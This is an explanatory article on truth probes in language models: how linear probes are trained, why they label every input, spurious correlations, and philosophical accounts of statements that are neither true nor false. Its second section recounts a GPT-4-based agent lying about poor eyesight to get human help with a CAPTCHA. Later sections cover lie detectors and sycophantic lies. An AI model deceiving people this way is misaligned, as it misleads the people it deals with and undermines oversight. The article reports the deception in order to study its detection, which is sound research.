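# Selectivity in truth probing: should a probe abstain on statements that are neither true nor false?

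## What is a truth probe, and why does it answer every time?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to label a statement the model is processing as true or false. Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the model, usually on hundreds or thousands of short sentences whose truth they have checked, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Most truth probes have only two possible outputs, so they label even a question, a sentence about a country that does not exist or a string of random words "true" or "false". Some researchers consider this a defect and want probes to have selectivity, which means abstaining (giving neither label) on text that is neither true nor false while still judging ordinary statements.

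Truth probes are attractive because a model's output can be false without showing it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, mention an agent built on GPT-4 that got a person to help it with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The agent had written in a scratchpad that it should make up an excuse, so anyone who read the scratchpad could spot the lie. Probes are for cases without such a note, which may be growing more common. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly.

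Truth probes also target plain errors. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper et al., 2023) compared the answers that two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave when asked with those of probes trained on their activations. On CREAK, a collection of factual claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's own answers were right 50.4% of the time, about chance, against 71.0% for the probe. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, the gap was under one percentage point. Only CREAK produced many cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. The comparison also favors the probe, because it had training examples and the model had none.

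### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates them, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its main model, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each. A ten-token statement therefore produces 320 activations in this model, and anyone building a probe has to choose among them.

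Most people use the activation at the last token because, as Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The last activation in "The earth is round" can therefore draw on the whole sentence, whereas the activation at "The" cannot contain anything about "round".

Marks and Tegmark checked this choice with an experiment on LLaMA-2-13B. They gave the model the claim "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it continue with TRUE or FALSE. Then they reran the prompt, replacing one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", and measured how far each swap pushed the model towards TRUE. The swaps mattered at the city name, at the end of the statement and its closing punctuation, and where the model produces its answer. They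 took their activations from the closing punctuation. At the final word, the most prominent differences sometimes concerned the word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts work from the early layers on, whereas probes for arithmetic work only in much later layers. Speaking of "the" truth direction in a model is therefore imprecise. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of this sort has a definite meaning only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset.

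### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, researchers collect statements, label each one true or false, run them through the model, and store one activation vector per statement with its label. They then fit a rule that predicts the label from the vector alone, without using the text. Researchers commonly fit the rule on 80% of the statements and measure its accuracy on the other 20%, the held-out data.

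Nearly all the probes in this literature are linear, which means that they compute a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w points along a line in activation space, the truth direction, and the score measures how far along that line the activation lies. Scores above a threshold, normally zero, count as "true", and the rest count as "false".

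Methods differ in how they find w. Logistic regression adjusts w and b step by step until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. The mean-difference probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, calculates w directly by subtracting the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. They found it about as accurate as logistic regression on their larger models, and its direction had more effect on the model's output. They tested this by shifting LLaMA-2-13B's activations along directions learned from one training set, to make the model treat false statements as true. The mean-difference direction achieved 85% of the full effect, and the logistic-regression direction achieved 33%.

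An example with two numbers per activation instead of 4,096 shows the whole procedure. The activations here are invented.

| Statement | Activation h | Label | Score s | Sigmoid of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (1.5, 0) | true | 3 | 0.95 |
| Lima is in Peru. | (0.5, 1) | true | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Peru. | (−0.5, −1) | false | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in France. | (−1.5, 0) | false | −3 | 0.05 |

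The true activations average (1, 0.5) and the false ones average (−1, −0.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, 1). All four activations average (0, 0), so b = 0 puts the threshold midway between the two groups. For "Paris is in France" the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0 = 3. The last column applies the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any score to between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1, and large negative scores approach 0. People tend to read the result as the probability that the statement is true.

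### Why every input gets a verdict

The same probe also scores the question "Where is Paris?", because the model computes an activation at the question mark just as it does at a full stop. If that activation is (0.5, −3), the score is 1 − 3 = −2, and the probe marks the question "false" with the same apparent confidence as "Paris is in Peru". The dataset from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) includes the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which uses generated names for two places that don't exist. If its activation happened to be (2, 3), its score would be 7 and its sigmoid value 0.999, so the probe would rate it as more surely true than anything in its training set.

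A probe is working normally when it classifies a question as true or false. The equation w·h + b = 0 describes a boundary that divides the space in two, and every vector falls on one side or the other (a vector exactly on the boundary is possible in principle, and a convention then assigns it to a side). Training doesn't teach the probe to treat questions differently, either. Marks and Tegmark, for instance, do not count "What country is Paris in? France" as having a truth value, and they leave such text out of their data. The probe's output on such text depends on where the boundary between true and false statements happens to lie.

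The sigmoid makes matters look worse because it turns distance from the boundary into apparent confidence, but that distance doesn't measure how closely an activation resembles the training examples. If we shift the activation of "Paris is in France" by (10, −20), to (11.5, −20), it is far from everything the probe trained on, yet its score is still 23 − 20 = 3. With 4,096 numbers per activation, an activation can move any distance along 4,095 independent directions without changing its score.

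Real probes behave in much the same way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied binary probes, which have only the labels true and false, to each token of a statement and got confident verdicts on words such as "the", "city" and "of", before the sentence had asserted anything. They also warn against reading sigmoid values as probabilities. If the values were calibrated, nine in ten statements scored 0.9 would be true, but the sigmoid does not ensure this. Even 0.5 is ambiguous, since it may mean that the model has no information either way or that the probe separates true from false poorly in that part of the space. Levinstein and Herrmann add that training penalises the probe, not the model, for inaccurate outputs, so even calibrated outputs need not match any degree of belief in the model.

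### Spurious correlations

Suppose a shopper learns to pick ripe avocados in a shop that stocks only one variety, whose skin darkens as it ripens. The rule "dark means ripe" works on the first fifty avocados and on the next fifty, but it fails in another shop whose variety stays green. The link between colour and ripeness was a spurious correlation, which held in the data the shopper learned from but not elsewhere. The second fifty avocados could not have revealed this because they were the same variety as the first.

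High held-out accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because the test sentences are of the same kind as the training sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that coincide with truth, or very nearly, in the usual datasets: a sentence may be commonly believed, true and easy to check online, or accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these instead would have scored very well on their test data. More data of the same sort helps little, because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence. This rules out "France is hexagonal" and "Caesar invaded Gaul due to his ambition", and the sentences that remain tend to be ones that people agree on and can look up.

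When two properties always coincide in a dataset, a probe's accuracy on that data can't show which one it reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this problem for probes whose training contexts always prescribe the true answer. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would then be trained on identical vectors with identical labels, so they would be the same probe. The two properties differ only in deceptive contexts, where the prescribed answer is false.

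That work, like most others, uses AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is guesswork and 0 is a complete reversal. In the deceptive contexts, the AUROC for truth and the AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to exactly 1, so a probe that scores high on one scores low on the other. At the model's final layer, probes trained on both kinds of context reached 1.000 for truth, while the probes trained on only the one kind scored near 0.

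Sometimes the wording alone can predict the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on short runs of characters and words from Marks and Tegmark's statements, without a language model. On most of the datasets, the classifiers did little better than guessing. On the two that compare numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), they reached an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a similar held-out score from a probe there is very little evidence about the model. Transfer to a different kind of statement is a harder test. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording classifier dropped to 0.49, while the original probes reached 0.97. This is good evidence that those probes pick up something beyond wording, but it does not establish that they pick up truth. Poulis and colleagues found early-layer probes with near-perfect held-out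 scores that ranked true and false statements the wrong way round once the statements contained "not".

### The method in 2026

Studies from 2022 to 2024 showed that a linear probe can separate simple true statements from simple false ones, and they also found the first failures. Later work has mostly examined how well probes work beyond their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes transfer well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to facts within fiction, but score about 0.55, barely better than chance, on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Training on all the domains together restored good performance. They reasonably interpret this to mean that a probe can transfer poorly because its training data failed to single out a general truth direction, even though the model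 has one.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier approaches to detecting truth, lies and deception on models of up to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the model is told to play a character such as a flat-earther, and the probe has to rank the factually correct answer above the one the character would give. On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90. Each also failed at least one of three other tests in which truth conflicts with a misleading feature. A new probe, also linear but trained on data designed to separate truth from those features, scored 0.98 on the role-play test and passed the other three, which is less surprising given that its training data targeted the features being tested. The researchers still describe current lie detectors as "far from reliable".

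Probes are used despite this. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a truth direction from Qwen3-32B as a measuring tool inside 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00 on held-out statements. Google runs activation probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not to judge truth (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The preferred designs in that paper are more complex than a single w·h + b. A small neural network first transforms the activations, and the probe then combines many tokens into one score. The last steps are still a sigmoid and a threshold. Such probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, but they become unreliable when inputs differ from the training data, for example by being much longer.

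AUROC measures only how well a probe's scores separate true statements from false ones, so a high score on a truth test doesn't show whether the probe is selective. A probe can reach a perfect 1.00 without being tested on any statement where it should abstain.

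## Which statements are neither true nor false?

To test a probe for selectivity, researchers need statements on which it should abstain. Papers on probing often use the label "neither" for two different kinds of statement. The first kind is truth-value gaps, which are declarative sentences that some philosophers hold are neither true nor false, regardless of who judges them. The second kind is unsupported statements, for which a model's training gives too little support either way. For example, "Napoleon sneezed on his tenth birthday" is presumably true or false, but no model is likely to have learned which.

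### Support in a model's training

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" by what the model knows. Write K for what a model learned in training, φ for a statement and ¬φ for its negation. P(φ | K) is the support that the model's knowledge gives the statement. With two thresholds, ζ and ξ, the definition runs:

- φ is true for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- φ is false for the model if P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
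- φ is neither if P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. A statement with support of 0.95 is true for the model, and a statement whose negation has support of 0.95 is false for it. If a statement and its negation both have support below 0.8, the statement is neither true nor false for the model.

The sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. But if the name never appeared in a model's training data, the model has no support for the sentence or its negation, and for that model the sentence is neither true nor false. For another model, trained on an atlas, the same sentence is false. A truth-value gap could not vary between models like this, because it doesn't depend on who is judging.

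P can't be an ordinary probability, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject that equation as a flawed assumption of earlier probes. Suppose a model has no information about Bissau, but does have the information that the world has about 200 countries. It could assign a probability of about 0.5% to Bissau being in any particular country, and 99.5% to Bissau not being there. The second figure is well above the threshold, so the statement that Bissau is in that country would be classified as false. For it to be classified as neither, P has to measure evidence about Bissau in particular, which can be almost zero for both the statement and its negation.

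Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so they can't easily list the statements it has no evidence about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead use statements containing made-up names, since a model can hardly have learned anything about a city invented for an experiment. They acknowledge that someone still has to check whether these statements resemble facts that are unknown, ambiguous or dependent on context.

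### Candidates for a gap

Vague claims are one candidate. If a man has lost about half his hair, "He is bald" may be neither true nor false. Some philosophers prefer to call it true to a degree, and others think baldness has a sharp boundary that nobody can find, so the sentence is either true or false. Claims about the future are another candidate. Aristotle's example was "There will be a sea battle tomorrow." If nothing yet settles whether the battle will happen, the sentence may have no truth value today. Alternatively, it may already be true or false, and we have to wait to find out which.

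Non-cognitivists about ethics hold that "Torture is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. On the simplest version of the view, the sentence is neither true nor false. But ordinary training text will contain far more support for it than for its negation, so by the support definition it could well be true for the model. A sentence can therefore have a gap without being unsupported. The reverse is also possible, as with the Bissau sentence.

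Statements about fiction are harder to classify. "Hamlet is a prince" is true in the play, but no such prince lived. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) treat statements about familiar fictional characters as neither true nor false, and separate them from statements about unfamiliar made-up things. Ying and colleagues instead treat truth within a fiction as one of five kinds of truth. The same sentence could therefore test abstention in one experiment and accuracy in another.

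Questions and commands, such as "Where is Paris?" and "Close the door", do not belong on this list because they are not statements. The support definition doesn't apply to them either, since a question has no negation for a model to support.

### The king of France

For probes, the most important candidates are statements with missing reference, in which a name or description refers to nothing. All the statements classed as neither true nor false in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's datasets rely on made-up words. Philosophers have argued about missing reference for more than a century, mostly over a single example.

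Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, discussed the sentence "The present king of France is bald", written when France had no king. According to the law of excluded middle, either this sentence or its negation is true. But the king would not appear on a complete list of bald things or on a complete list of things that are not bald, so neither seems to be true.

His own solution was to rewrite the sentence. "The F is G" means "There is exactly one F, and it is G", so the sentence about the king includes the claim that France has a king. That claim is false, and so the whole sentence is false. Its negation has two readings:

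- "There is exactly one king of France, and he is not bald." This is false too, for the same reason. Russell says that "the king of France" has a primary occurrence here.
- "It is not the case that there is exactly one king of France and he is bald." This is true. Here the phrase has a secondary occurrence, inside the part that "not" applies to.

The second reading is the logical negation of the original sentence, so one of the two is true and the law of excluded middle still holds.

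Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, objected that someone who uses the phrase "the king of France" takes it for granted that there is a king and does not assert it. The king's existence is a presupposition. Cohen (2008), in *Strawson*, explains that for Russell, a sentence that attributes a property to the king of France cannot be true unless there is one, whereas for Strawson it cannot be true *or false* unless there is one. A speaker has to pick something out before attributing a property to it. If that fails, the speaker has attributed nothing and, in Strawson's words, "we simply fail to say anything true or false" (quoted in *The King of France*, 2013).

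Strawson wavered over whether a sentence about the king of France, who does not exist, makes a claim that is neither true nor false or makes no definite claim at all. *The King of France*, a blog post on logic, develops something close to the second idea in dependent type theory, a formal language in which every expression must have a type. There, one must show that France has exactly one king before introducing the term "the king of France".

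Ordinary judgements about such sentences don't settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on descriptions collects examples from both sides. Stephen Neale pointed out that "My mother is dating the present king of France" seems plainly false, which favors Russell. But people hesitate over "The present king of France read Anna Karenina" and are readier to call "The present king of France wrote Anna Karenina" false. Kai von Fintel and Stephen Yablo suggest that we judge such sentences by adding the imaginary king to our other beliefs and looking for a clash. We already believe that Tolstoy wrote the book, so the second sentence clashes. Anders Schoubye replied that we also reject "The present king of France is a bald Nazi", though it contradicts nothing most of us already believed. He also showed that context can change the verdict on a single sentence. If someone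 has just remarked that all the royals at a party are standing, "The present king of France is sitting in a chair" sounds false. Experimenters usually give a probe isolated sentences, without the conversation that might decide such cases.

Russell made two replies to Strawson in 1957. In one, he imagined a country where people may not hold public office if they consider it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. Russell thought an atheist would look rather shifty if he took office by saying he considered the sentence neither true nor false. The other reply, which Tensmeyer discusses in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, was that what to call "false" is "purely a verbal question". If Russell was right about that, researchers may label sentences like the one about the Ruler either way, but they should hesitate to mark a probe as mistaken for following the other usage.

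### Staakess and Marbate

Russell's analysis is about descriptions, but the dataset sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" contains names. He extended the analysis to names by treating them as shortened descriptions. "Apollo", for example, stands for whatever a classical dictionary gives, such as "the sun-god". No dictionary describes Staakess, so the best available description is something like "the city named 'Staakess'". Saul Kripke and Michael Devitt considered such descriptions circular as an account of how names refer, because they explain what a name refers to by mentioning what it names. This is a serious objection to a theory of names, but it doesn't show that replacing the name with the description gives the sentence the wrong truth value.

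On this analysis, the sentence means that exactly one city is named "Staakess", exactly one place is named "Marbate", and the city is in that place. That is false, so a binary probe that outputs "false" is correct by Russell's standard, even though the dataset counts this output as an error.

The negation, "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate", is ambiguous. If "not" applies to the whole claim, including the claims that both places exist, the sentence is true. If "not" doesn't apply to one of those existence claims, the sentence still asserts that a non-existent place exists, so it is false. The city dataset contains 876 affirmative neither statements and 876 negated ones. If a probe marked every affirmative one "false" and every negated one "true", Russell could accept all 1,752 verdicts, but all of them would be wrong by the dataset's labels. Training on real cities can't teach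 a probe which reading to use, because the two readings agree whenever the places exist.

Strawson's view gives the dataset's label limited support. In *Identifying reference and truth-values*, Strawson (1964) restricted his theory to some cases of missing reference. It still covers a statement about what the king of France is like, but he counts a statement that someone is at the local swimming-pool, in a town without one, as simply false. Our sentence is about "Staakess", so it is plausibly neither true nor false. "The city of Paris is located in Marbate" looks more like the swimming-pool case, and Strawson could call it false. Cohen also argues that the theory of truth-value gaps works best for words whose reference depends on context, such as "she" or "this", and "The city of Staakess" contains no such words.

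A third dataset, on word definitions, classifies "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" as neither true nor false. But synonyms are words that share a meaning, and two made-up words with no meaning don't share one. This sentence could therefore reasonably be called true, however we classify statements about the king of France.

Logicians can also handle empty names without turning them into descriptions. Classical logic assumes that every name refers to something. Free logics drop the assumption, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) sorts them by what they do with simple sentences that contain an empty name:

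- Negative free logic makes all of them false. Aristotle had suggested this for "Socrates is sick" and "Socrates is well" if Socrates does not exist. The Staakess sentence is false and its negation is true.
- Neutral free logic gives such sentences a third value, which puts both the Staakess sentence and its negation among the neither statements.
- Positive free logic lets some of them be true, at least identities such as "Staakess is Staakess". One version adds a stock of non-existent objects, so that "Staakess is located in Marbate" is true if those two objects stand in that relation. For names invented a moment ago, nothing seems to decide whether they do.

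Another method, supervaluation, starts by leaving the Staakess sentence without a value. It then considers every completion, meaning every way of giving the empty names something to refer to. A sentence is true if it is true in every completion, false if it is false in every completion, and otherwise neither. The Staakess sentence is true in some completions and false in others, so it is neither true nor false. However, "Staakess is located in Marbate or it is not" is true in all of them. By this standard, a probe that abstained on every sentence containing an unfamiliar name would be wrong about the longer sentence.

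### Sentences about the probe itself

Paradoxical sentences can also seem neither true nor false. If "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true, so an obvious response is to call it neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* explains why this response fails for "This sentence is not true". If that sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it states, so it is true.

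Abel Jansma, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, adapts the paradox to probes in *Truth is not a direction* (2026). His sentence, slightly shortened, is "The truth probe scores this sentence as false". If the probe outputs "true", the sentence is false, and if it outputs "false", the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. This is a diagonal argument, a method that Gödel, Tarski and Turing used to show the limits of proof, truth definitions and computer programs. It takes a system that is supposed to judge every case and constructs a case where the correct answer is the opposite of the system's output. Jansma concludes that no probe can capture truth exactly for a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can.

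Jansma's sentence is less mysterious than the liar sentence, because a real probe produces a definite output, and that output makes the sentence true or false. The only problem is with the probe's verdict, which raises the question of whether abstaining would help. The table gives the truth values of Jansma's sentence and a strengthened version for each possible response from the probe.

| Probe's output | "The probe scores this sentence as false" | "The probe does not score this sentence as true" |
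|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| abstains | false | true |

If the probe abstains on Jansma's sentence, the sentence is false, because the probe has not scored it as false. The probe avoids a wrong verdict but leaves a false statement unscored, and scoring that statement as false would have made it true. If the probe abstains on the strengthened sentence, it leaves a true statement unscored. Abstaining therefore avoids error but makes the probe's verdicts incomplete, much as a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove Gödel's sentence "This sentence has no proof", even though the sentence is true.

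Abstaining avoids this problem only if it means giving no verdict. If the probe's third output instead classifies a sentence as having no truth value, it is wrong about both sentences, because each has a truth value in the last row of the table. No probe can therefore be selective about every sentence in English. This limit matters little in practice, because the argument applies only to sentences about the probe's own output, and the usual test sets contain none.

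Jansma tested such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. He trained it on 120 labelled sentences, and it classified 94% of 36 others correctly, with mistakes only on arithmetic such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone did not cause an error. Its scores on the diagonal sentences were scattered. The argument would hold whatever the scores were, and he presents the test only as an illustration.

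He also considers letting truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. If "This sentence is not true" has the value x, it should also have the value 1 − x, so x must be 1/2. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" is still paradoxical. If its score is below 0.5, it is true and should have scored 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, it is false and should have scored 0. Limiting the language to claims whose truth varies smoothly with the score would guarantee a consistent value, but it would rule out precise claims like this one. An ordinary probe's sigmoid values also lie between 0 and 1, but that alone does not mean the probe follows such a scheme.

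### Even odds and suspended judgement

A value of 1/2 for the liar sentence is not a degree of belief, or credence. If someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, "The coin landed heads" is already true or false, and a sensible observer has a credence of 0.5 in it. Someone who accepts Strawson's view and knows that Staakess was invented is confident that neither the Staakess sentence nor its negation is true, so the credence that each is true should be near 0.

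With thresholds of 0.8, the support definition labels both cases "neither". For the coin, support might be 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. For the Staakess sentence, it might be close to 0 on both sides, either because the model has no information or because it encodes that there is no such city. In the second case, the result also depends on Russell's two readings of "not". If "not" applies to the whole claim, the model's information strongly supports the negation, so the definition makes the sentence false for the model. On this reading, the case for the label "neither" gets weaker as the model encodes more information about which places exist.

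Suspended judgement is different again, because it requires having considered a question and left it open. It does not require even odds. Someone with one ticket in a million-ticket lottery may be almost certain that it will lose and still treat the question as open until the draw. Suspending judgement also leaves room for an answer to turn up, whereas someone who believes that a sentence is neither true nor false thinks there is no answer to find. A probe could abstain because the model is in any of these states, or because the probe itself is weak.

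The next table sets the views side by side, with the support definition in the last column.

| Statement | Verdicts on its truth value | Verdict for a model, by support |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Bissau is in Congo" | False | False if the model knows enough, otherwise neither |
| "The coin landed heads" (fair coin, covered) | True or false, but unknown | Neither |
| "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" | False (Russell, negative free logic); neither (Strawson, neutral free logic); true or false (positive free logic) | Neither if the model has no information; possibly false if it has recognised that Staakess does not exist |
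| "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" | True or false, depending on the reading (Russell); true (negative free logic); neither (Strawson, neutral free logic); true or false (positive free logic) | Neither if the model has no information; possibly true if it has recognised that Staakess does not exist |
| "Hamlet is a prince" | False (Russell); true within the play; neither, on some views | Probably true, if training text about the play counts as support |
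| "He is bald" (borderline case) | Neither; true to a degree; true or false, but unknowable | Depends on how people in the training text use the word |
| "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" | Neither, if the future is open; otherwise already true or false | Usually neither |
| "Torture is wrong" | Neither (non-cognitivists); true or false (their opponents) | Probably true |
| "The probe does not score this sentence as true" | False if the probe outputs "true", otherwise true | Neither, unless the model can predict the probe's output |
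| "Where is Paris?" | None, because it is not a statement | The definition does not apply |

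## What does a failure to abstain show about a probe?

If a probe labels the Staakess sentence "true", it has made a mistake on almost any account of empty names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad draw a further conclusion, that such a probe may be picking up something other than truth on ordinary statements too. Selectivity is one of five criteria they propose for a truth probe:

- Correlation: the probe is accurate on held-out statements from the dataset it trained on.
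- Generalization: it is also accurate on statements about other subjects or in other wording.
- Selectivity: it abstains on statements that have no truth value or that the model could not have learned about.
- Manipulation: shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction changes the model's output in a predictable way.
- Locality: the shift mainly affects relevant words. On a yes-or-no question, it should change the chances of "yes" and "no", not of "elephant".

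They report correlation and selectivity together in one number, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labelling and 0 for random labelling. This makes it hard to tell which of the two has failed. On a test set of 100 true, 100 false and 100 neither statements, a probe scores 0.58 if it labels every true and false statement correctly but splits the neither statements evenly between "true" and "false". It also scores 0.58 if it abstains on exactly the neither statements but confuses true with false 42% of the time.

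### Two philosophical standards

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare selectivity to a condition from the philosophy of representation. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding asks when a model's activations represent a property of its input, such as whether a word is a noun. She proposes three conditions. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

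The possibility of misrepresentation matters to Harding because it helps to explain a model's failures. Suppose the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation to encode "noun" without altering anything else in it. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

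Misrepresentation is only loosely connected to a failure to abstain, which is an error in the probe rather than in the model. An activation can misrepresent a property only if there is a correct label, and a sentence with a truth-value gap has none if the only options are "true" and "false". Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all, and a model with no information about Staakess seems closer to the latter.

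Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set four standards for calling something in a model belief-like, all of them matters of degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to decide what to output.

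They consider Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for their purposes, because anything that assigns truth values could assign a wrong one. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) also omits this condition from its set of sufficient conditions for representation.

None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards requires abstention, but they come close in a footnote, where they suggest also testing claims on which a model could not reasonably have a firm belief, such as "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way". They would use these claims to check calibration, so the ideal output is presumably a probability near 0.5. Giving that probability is different from denying that the claim has a truth value, which it surely has.

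Their coherence standard also suggests a test that does not depend on any theory of truth-value gaps. A probe that confidently labels both the Staakess sentence and its negation "true" is inconsistent, and the two labels cannot both be correct under Russell's account, Strawson's account or any of the free logics.

### An older meaning of "selectivity"

The word "selectivity" already had another meaning in research on probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Then they set a control task in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that never changed, so "the" might always count as a plural noun. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help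 with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

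The large network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. In 2022, *Probing via Prompting* questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. The paper tested a prompting-based probe that looked unselective because it reached 74% on a control task, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

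Two 2026 papers still use the older meaning of selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, defines it this way, as does *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, with AUROC in place of accuracy. One of the latter paper's controls shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position in a model's reasoning. The real probes beat these controls on both models tested, by an average of about 0.28 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

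Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measures how much a probe's success could be due to memorising, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's concerns the probe's output on statements that are neither true nor false. A linear truth probe may have little capacity to memorise and still never abstain, while a large network with a third label, "neither", may abstain correctly and also memorise very well.

Control tasks also need adapting for truth probes. Each statement usually occurs only once in a dataset, so any probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on held-out statements, even if it memorised the training labels. Researchers would have to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as the names of countries.

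### The argument from selectivity

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad state their general conclusion cautiously: poor selectivity "indicates that the probe might capture spurious correlations". In a case study of a mean-difference probe, they infer from its confident verdicts on neither statements that it relies on "spurious proxies rather than genuine veracity signals". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

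1. A neither statement has no truth value, so a truth probe has nothing to read there.
2. This probe gives confident verdicts on neither statements.
3. A confident verdict where there is no truth to read comes from something else.
4. Whatever produces the verdicts on neither statements also produces the verdicts on true and false ones.

It follows that the probe's verdicts on true and false statements come from something other than truth.

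Premise 1 is doubtful for many test statements. Russell would call the Staakess sentence false, and unsupported statements may well be true or false. Most cities are not in any given country, so a probe that tends to label sentences about unfamiliar cities "false" may even be responding to something relevant to truth. For affirmative sentences that place a city in a country, a confident "true" is therefore stronger evidence against a probe than a confident "false".

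Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on what counts as a confident score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count a score as confident if it falls within the range typical of true or false statements, which is better than trusting sigmoid values. In their case study of Llama-3-8B, most statements that were neither true nor false scored within that range.

Premise 3 is hard to deny, but it establishes less than it seems to. At the magnetic pole, the Earth's field points straight down, so a compass has no horizontal direction to follow. Something else, perhaps friction or a nearby piece of iron, determines where the needle comes to rest, but that doesn't show that the compass is unreliable in Paris.

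The argument needs premise 4, the weakest of the four, to get from the pole to Paris. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about brains. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes a fox at dusk. It might represent dogs and occasionally be wrong, or represent "dog or fox at dusk" and always be right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with it. Similarly, a probe that outputs "true" both for true statements and for statements that are neither true nor false could be a truth probe that makes mistakes or an accurate probe for "true or neither".

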